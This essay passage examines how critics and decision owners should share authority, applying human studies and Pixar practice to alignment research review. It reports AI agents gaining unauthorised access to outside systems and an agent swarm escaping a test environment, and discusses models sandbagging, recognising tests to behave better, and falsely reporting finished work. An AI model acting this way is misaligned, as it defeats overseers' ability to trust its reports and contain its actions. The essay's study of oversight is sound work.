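If critics only advise, someone else has to choose. Keum and See (2017), in *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection*, found that having a boss may hurt people's ability to generate ideas but help them select good ones. They asked 101 adults online to imagine being a junior manager and to suggest ways to protect the environment. Some expected a vice president to assess their work, and others expected only their peers to. Participants then picked the best five ideas from among their own and 20 others that supposedly came from colleagues.

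Participants with a boss produced fewer ideas than those without one, averaging 6.7 compared with 7.8. But they chose colleagues' ideas more often, 63% of the time compared with 51%. Random choice would have given nearly three quarters, so participants in both groups favoured their own ideas. Outside raters found the ideas chosen by the group with a boss slightly more original but no more feasible. These effects were modest, and Keum and See used one-tailed tests, which make a difference easier to find because they cover only the predicted direction.

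Keum and See found a similar pattern in three years of sales from 16 brands at one fashion company. More hierarchical brands sold a larger share of the basic clothes they made, which depend mostly on choosing well among past designs, but a slightly smaller share of their trendy clothes, which depend on new designs. For trendy clothes planned well ahead, hierarchy went with fewer flops but also fewer hits, the same trade-off a veto creates. The brands may have differed in other ways, and the hierarchy scores came from only 13 designers.

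Together, these studies give some support to having peers criticize work openly while it is taking shape, then having one person other than its author choose. At Pixar, by contrast, directors choose among the notes on their own films. None of the studies directly compared critics who could only advise with critics who could block.

### A team of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested criticism and authority in teams of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all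 running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. These reviewers did more than advise, since a programmer could not finish a piece of work until its reviewer approved it. In an arrangement closer to advisory criticism, programmers had to report any safety concern to the project manager, who decided what to do. That did not close the gap on the sepsis task either.

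The most helpful change was to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to edit any file, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. A second task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. The table shows the average safety gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
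|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead alone made a large difference on sepsis and almost none on news. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. In ordinary teams, an agent noticed in only about 27% of runs that the sepsis program was failing patients. Each agent had its own piece to write, and often none of them tested the whole program, so a duty to report concerns would have done little good.

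This is only loose evidence about human teams. The agents had no careers or friendships to protect, and they were copies of one model, so they probably shared more blind spots than colleagues do. All five models came from Anthropic. But psychologists first described diffusion of responsibility in people, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, so it seems reasonable to expect human critics to also miss problems that fall between their assignments. The Braintrust guards against this by watching the whole film, and the director can change any part of it.

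### When advice is too weak

Having critics only advise suits Pixar partly because directors suffer when their films are bad, but other people suffer too. Catmull writes that the crew worked "inhumane hours" to rescue *Toy Story 2* and that many developed repetitive stress injuries. The animators had not chosen the first team or let its problems continue so late into production.

The earlier example of an untested objection shows how this distorts a decision. The critic had a 5% chance of being right, and if so, going ahead would do 100 times as much harm as stopping needlessly, so the project should stop. But if the decision owner bears all of the loss from stopping and less than 19% of the harm from going ahead, the owner's part of the expected harm is smaller than the expected loss from stopping. A selfish owner will then go ahead. One who bears a tenth of the harm will do so even after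 accepting everything the critic said, and neither better arguments nor a guaranteed reply can fix this. The officials who set US policy were in no danger, while people with no say in it were being killed around Dacca.

One remedy is to let critics block the work on a few stated grounds, as NASA's technical authorities can when a project wants an exception to a technical requirement. But critics can have distorted incentives too. If the objection has only a 0.5% chance of being right, the same project should go ahead, yet a critic who would take all the blame for an accident and feel less than half of the loss from stopping would still block it. So where advice is too weak, the final ruling should go to someone who answers for both the accident and the loss from stopping. Where the work is easy to undo and its owner bears most of the harm, as with an early story reel, a veto would stop work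 unnecessarily and prevent little damage.

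## Which features could carry over to alignment research

Some alignment work is as easy to undo as an early story reel. A team that tries a training method on a copy of a model can delete the copy if the method fails. Other decisions, such as releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous, risk harming people who had no say in them. A single review procedure would be too strict for the experiment or too weak for the release.

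The procedures in other fields also rely on five conditions: an agreed target, tests that need few resources, small reversible steps, independent critics and several candidates at once. Alignment researchers often meet these conditions when they study today's models, but much less often when they try to predict how more capable systems will behave.

### An agreed target

Narrow questions in alignment do have agreed targets. One such question is how accurately a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can estimate whether the model is being deceptive. If researchers have a set of answers they know to be honest or deceptive, anyone can count how often the probe is right. Researchers can also measure the effect of a training method by giving the same test to a model with the training and a model without it.

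Both sides still have to agree on where the score applies. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In a test where half the answers are deceptive, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive in ordinary use, fewer than 2% of its flags there are correct.

Broader targets are harder to agree on. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. Which behaviour is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters compared with no answer, which the test can't measure.

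There is no agreed target for the largest question, whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't usually make standardised claims about this risk that outsiders could check. Good benchmark scores may mean only that training taught a model to do well on the benchmark.

Anthropic has made its claims somewhat easier to criticise. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. One is that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and it rests on four narrower claims. A critic can therefore identify which claim fails, as a referee can identify a faulty step in a proof. But in two of the four, the claim is only that something is "somewhat unlikely", and it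 is hard to think of an observation that would refute that.

Thresholds written in advance should help, as long as people can agree whether a model has crossed them. The evaluation group METR reviewed the August report's section on AI systems taking over research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. With NIST's security minimum, a critic at least knows what to calculate.

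### Cheap tests

Researchers can run a current model through thousands of tasks automatically. If it makes false claims in 20% of 1,000 tasks before a new kind of training and in 8% afterwards, the margin of error on that 12-point drop is only about three points. Measuring rare behaviour takes far more tests. If 10,000 tests turn up no dangerous act, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, or 300 dangerous acts in a million uses.

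Quick tests can also mislead. In one OpenAI test of whether models keep a password secret, three models scored perfectly, so the test could not distinguish between them. In another, Anthropic's models matched o3 only after researchers accounted for mistakes by the program that graded the answers.

A more serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report also lists this possibility among its limitations. It could undermine several pieces of evidence at once. Suppose four separate checks would each miss severe misalignment 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all four miss it only 0.16% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can recognise and fool all four, that figure rises to just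 over 5%.

Researchers can test how good their checks are by planting a flaw and seeing whether investigators find it, as the BMJ experiment did with medical papers. In 2025, Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which teams looked for an objective that colleagues had planted in a model. The teams did not know what the objective was.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game about models that hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. For the main game, a red team prepared five models. Some underperformed under certain conditions, and the others were harmless decoys, some with odd behaviors meant to look suspicious. A blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase and 80 in the second to work out which were which.

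A referee enforced the limits and judged the blue team's evidence. To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every model that was sandbagging and at most 50% to every decoy, and give clear evidence for each model it identified as sandbagging. The blue team lost because it could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the decoys.

The decoys are the feature most worth copying, because they let the organisers count false stops as well as false passes. Taylor and colleagues also kept the result of the game separate from what they found once they knew the answers. They did not treat methods that looked promising afterwards as strong evidence that the blue team could have won. They could not estimate a catch rate from ten models over two games with a single blue team. The red team had also trained the flaw in directly, and a flaw that developed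 by accident might be easier or harder to catch.

### Criticism by counterexample

Critics can look for ways in which a method would fail on a system that doesn't exist yet and so can't be tested. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a procedure in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a counterexample. The report applies this procedure to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

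In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions and picks a series that leads to a video people like. The trouble is that a thief could take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predictor may have worked this out, because it had to know about the tampering to predict the picture. The builder wants to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's knowledge. One round goes like this:

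1. The builder suggests training the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hoping that it will stay honest in harder cases.
2. The breaker specifies a test case. The predictor and the people who write the training answers both reason with networks of linked probabilities, but their networks are different.
3. The builder says what the reporter should do, which is to translate the predictor's knowledge into terms people use. It would then answer that the diamond is gone.
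4. The breaker describes a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer instead. It would say that the diamond is safe.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because people were right about all the simple cases. There is therefore no reason to expect training to produce the honest one, and the breaker wins the round.

In this procedure, the breaker has to describe a reporter that does perfectly in training and misleads people later. Saying that the method might not generalise isn't enough. However, the breaker only has to show that the situation is possible, not that it is likely, so the builder carries nearly all the burden of proof.

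Rejecting any method that fails in some imaginable case would be a terrible rule for deciding which projects to fund, since almost every practical method does. The rule is reasonable for early theoretical work, where the builder can respond to a counterexample with a new proposal the same day. Even there, Christiano and colleagues see some value in broken strategies, and expect that even some of the simplest would play a role in a practical attempt at alignment. A counterexample of this kind is best used to help decide what to test.

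### Small, reversible steps

Most experiments with training methods are easy to reverse, because researchers can keep the original model and delete the altered copy. A company can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. But the company can't undo what the model has already done, and if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people will have copies.

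Research is less contained than it looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for AI developers.

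A rule that lets research continue despite objections must not apply to objections that the experiment itself is unsafe. Before a risky test begins, someone outside the team should confirm that the model can't reach anything it could damage.

### Independent critics

OpenAI and Anthropic were good critics of each other in 2025 for the same reasons that rival cryptographers are. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the tests found no serious misalignment in any of the models, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. OpenAI valued the chance to see its models in situations its own tests did not cover, such as whistleblowing.

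The exercise had limits as a review. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people who had looked for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, so those tests could easily miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Each company also knew that both were about to publish findings about the other's models, which may have encouraged restraint. The models were already public, so the tests could not delay their release.

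Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a staged review, in which the developer makes an argument and an outside reviewer then judges it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR (2025), which saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) later found that a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

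METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because their judgment depends on the models' limited abilities, it has to be made again whenever those abilities grow.

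The terms of that review were weak. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change. But when a company can veto a review, readers of a favourable one have reason to wonder whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

Anthropic has since changed the terms. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, but it could remove confidential facts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence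 could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore get an informed opinion from people with good access, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

Gathering material for outside reviewers can reveal problems before the reviewers read any of it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases like the break-ins described above and found three. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic staff came across a set the search had missed, which led them to the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

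Critics inside a company are in a harder position. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

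The researchers gave a different account, ABC News reports. Korbak was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement.

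The published facts don't settle who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, because someone can mishandle confidential information while doing useful safety work. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal for talking to an evaluator will tell it less, and a company that can't rely on them to protect its secrets will let the evaluator see less. It would help to agree in writing, before an investigation begins, what staff may share. Someone outside the managers' chain of command, like NASA's technical authorities, could then rule on disputed disclosures.

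### Several candidates at once

Researchers can often try several alignment methods in parallel, at least on small models, by training copies of the same model in different ways and dropping the methods that do badly. Theoretical proposals are even easier to pursue in parallel. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ways to make models report what they know. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. It also gave counterexamples to several other approaches to show why each one might fail.

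As in cryptography, related candidates may fail together. Ten training methods that all reward a model for answers people judge to be honest have the same weakness as the reporter in ARC's example, because a model could do well by learning what people will believe. A better set would include some methods that don't depend on those judgements. The number of candidates also shrinks as models grow, since few companies could afford to train their largest model several times just to compare methods.

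### A project in four stages

These conditions suggest a procedure in which reviewers start by giving advice and can block the project mainly at the end. Suppose a model that writes software sometimes reports that it has finished a task when it has not, and a team wants to reduce this kind of deception by rewarding the model for admitting failure. The team can measure the result by giving the model tasks it knows are impossible and counting how often the model reports success. The project could go through four stages.

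| Stage | Admissible objections | Deadline | Decision owner | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea note | The aim is unclear, the idea has failed before, or there is a specific way it could fail | 1 week | Project lead | The note defines deception and names a result that would end the project |
| Design review | A flaw would make the results impossible to interpret, or the experiment itself is dangerous | 2 weeks | Senior researcher outside the team | A fixed plan covers the tests, the comparison model, the checks and containment |
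| Results review | The team left the plan, failed a check or overstated its conclusions | 2 weeks | The same researcher | The team reports the results, whatever they are, with a list of open risks |
| Decision to deploy | The planned use could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone can test for it yet | 4 weeks | Executive who answers for both accidents and delays | Every objection has a written answer, and the approval names the models, uses and grounds for withdrawal |

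At the first stage, a critic might warn that the model could learn to always admit failure. The project lead is free to ignore this but would be wise to add some possible tasks to the test. The design review then requires that the trained model still complete possible tasks and report those successes correctly. The plan also requires the untrained model to make false reports on at least 10% of the impossible tasks, since otherwise the training would have little to reduce.

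The registered report format works well for alignment experiments with a fixed test. If the rate of false reports falls from 20% to 8%, for example, a critic who would have preferred another definition of deception is too late to hold up the report at the results review. However, the critic may raise the definition again at the last stage if it affects whether people could be harmed. A company should not release a dangerous model because the objection came late.

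Once reviewers have approved the design, the burden of proof passes to the critics, as in a registered report. Before deployment, the burden returns to the developer, who has to show that the planned use is safe enough even if no critic objects.

At the earlier error rates, only 28% of sound projects would survive if each of the four stages had three reviewers and every reviewer had a veto. About 89% would survive under this scheme, in which reviewers can stop work only at the design review and the decision to deploy, and a decision owner rules on each objection. But about 10% of flawed projects would also get through, compared with almost none under the vetoes. That is too many for a dangerous system, so riskier deployments need more or better checks at the last stage. These figures don't include the effect of the experiment's own results, which should reveal some of those flaws.

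The deadlines allow nine weeks of review in total, but other researchers can use the results after five. If work loses 3% of its value each week, as in the earlier example, the results keep 86% of their value by then. Waiting all nine weeks for the deployment decision would reduce that to 76%.

### What an objection should contain

A critic at a design review might suspect that the model will only learn to recognise the team's test tasks. Filling in a short form makes the suspicion specific enough to settle.

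| Question | The critic's entry |
|---|---|
| What is the objection? | The model will be honest in recognisable tests and nowhere else |
| What do you expect to see? | False reports fall on the test tasks but stay above 15% on disguised ones |
| What would answer the objection? | A rate below 10% on the disguised tasks |
| What is the test? | 500 impossible tasks modelled on ordinary work, which the team never uses in training |
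| What would it cost? | Three working days and $4,000 of computing |
| Which decision would it change? | Whether the method may go forward to the deployment decision |

If the training leaves the true rate on disguised tasks at 20%, there is less than a 1% chance that the test gives a result of 15% or lower. If the true rate is 8%, there is about a 4% chance of a result above 10%. Both sides should know before the test that the decision owner would have to rule on any result between 10% and 15%.

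The last question on the form helps most to avoid delay. If no possible result would change a decision, the critic's point may still belong in the discussion of the results, but the team should not delay the project over it. A critic who can't name a test may leave that line blank and estimate the likelihood and size of the harm instead.

### When a method may fail in more capable models

The hardest objection for this procedure to handle is that the method works now but will fail in a more capable model. The critic expects that such a model will learn to make false reports that nobody can detect. The developer can't fully test this prediction until someone builds the model, and by then may already be relying on the method.

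This objection is serious. ARC's example shows how the problem could arise, because a model trained on cases people can check may learn to tell them what they would believe anyway. METR judged risk to be low mainly because abilities were limited, which implies that some of today's reassurance will not last. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

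The team could partly test the critic's objection by trying the method on a series of increasingly capable models. If it removes 70% of false reports in the weakest, 60% in the next and 45% in the strongest, the critic has good evidence that the method weakens as models become more capable. A steady 60% would be mildly reassuring, though it would not rule out a sudden change. The team could also hide some of the records from the people who check the reports, which would give today's model part of the advantage over its checkers that a stronger model would have.

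If these tests don't settle the objection, the results review should record it as an open risk. Rejecting the project would make little sense, because the same objection applies to nearly every method researchers can test today, including any that would turn out to work. Dismissing the objection would be just as bad, because it may be right and people will forget it. The record needs an owner and a trigger that automatically reopens the objection, such as a new model that can do tasks none of the tested models could. Without a trigger, a list of open risks can become a backlog that nobody reads, like unanswered requests for action at NASA.

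The objection should be able to block deployment, where being wrong does the most harm. If it has a 20% chance of being right, the rule for untested objections favors stopping when the harm from going ahead would be more than four times the loss from stopping. In a contained experiment, the main harm is some wasted work, and stopping would lose the evidence that could settle the question. If a powerful model is to act with little supervision, the harm could easily be thousands of times greater than the loss from a delay.

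Approval should cover the models that the team tested, and the objection should block any plan to rely on the method in a more capable model, especially in place of other safeguards. The developer could still use the method there as an extra precaution. If the objection could also keep the method out of the current model, users would be left with a model that makes false reports 20% of the time when one with an 8% rate was available. The same objection would then block every later method too.

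Some people will think this too generous to research. A promising result creates pressure to deploy, and a company that trusts its alignment methods may build stronger models sooner. Companies also use new models internally before anyone else can, and Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use of its models than from internal use. A model that writes code with access to a company's own systems should therefore count as deployed, even if the company calls the work research. The block should apply once a model has that access, and only contained experiments should be exempt.

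To lift the block, the developer would repeat the original tests on the new model and run an auditing game with versions of it, some trained to make false reports and some harmless. An outside evaluator would then publish its verdict. If the auditors can't tell the deceptive versions from the harmless ones, the decision owner would have to judge the method as if nobody had tested it on that model, even if it did well on the original tests. The developer would then have to show that its other safeguards are enough.
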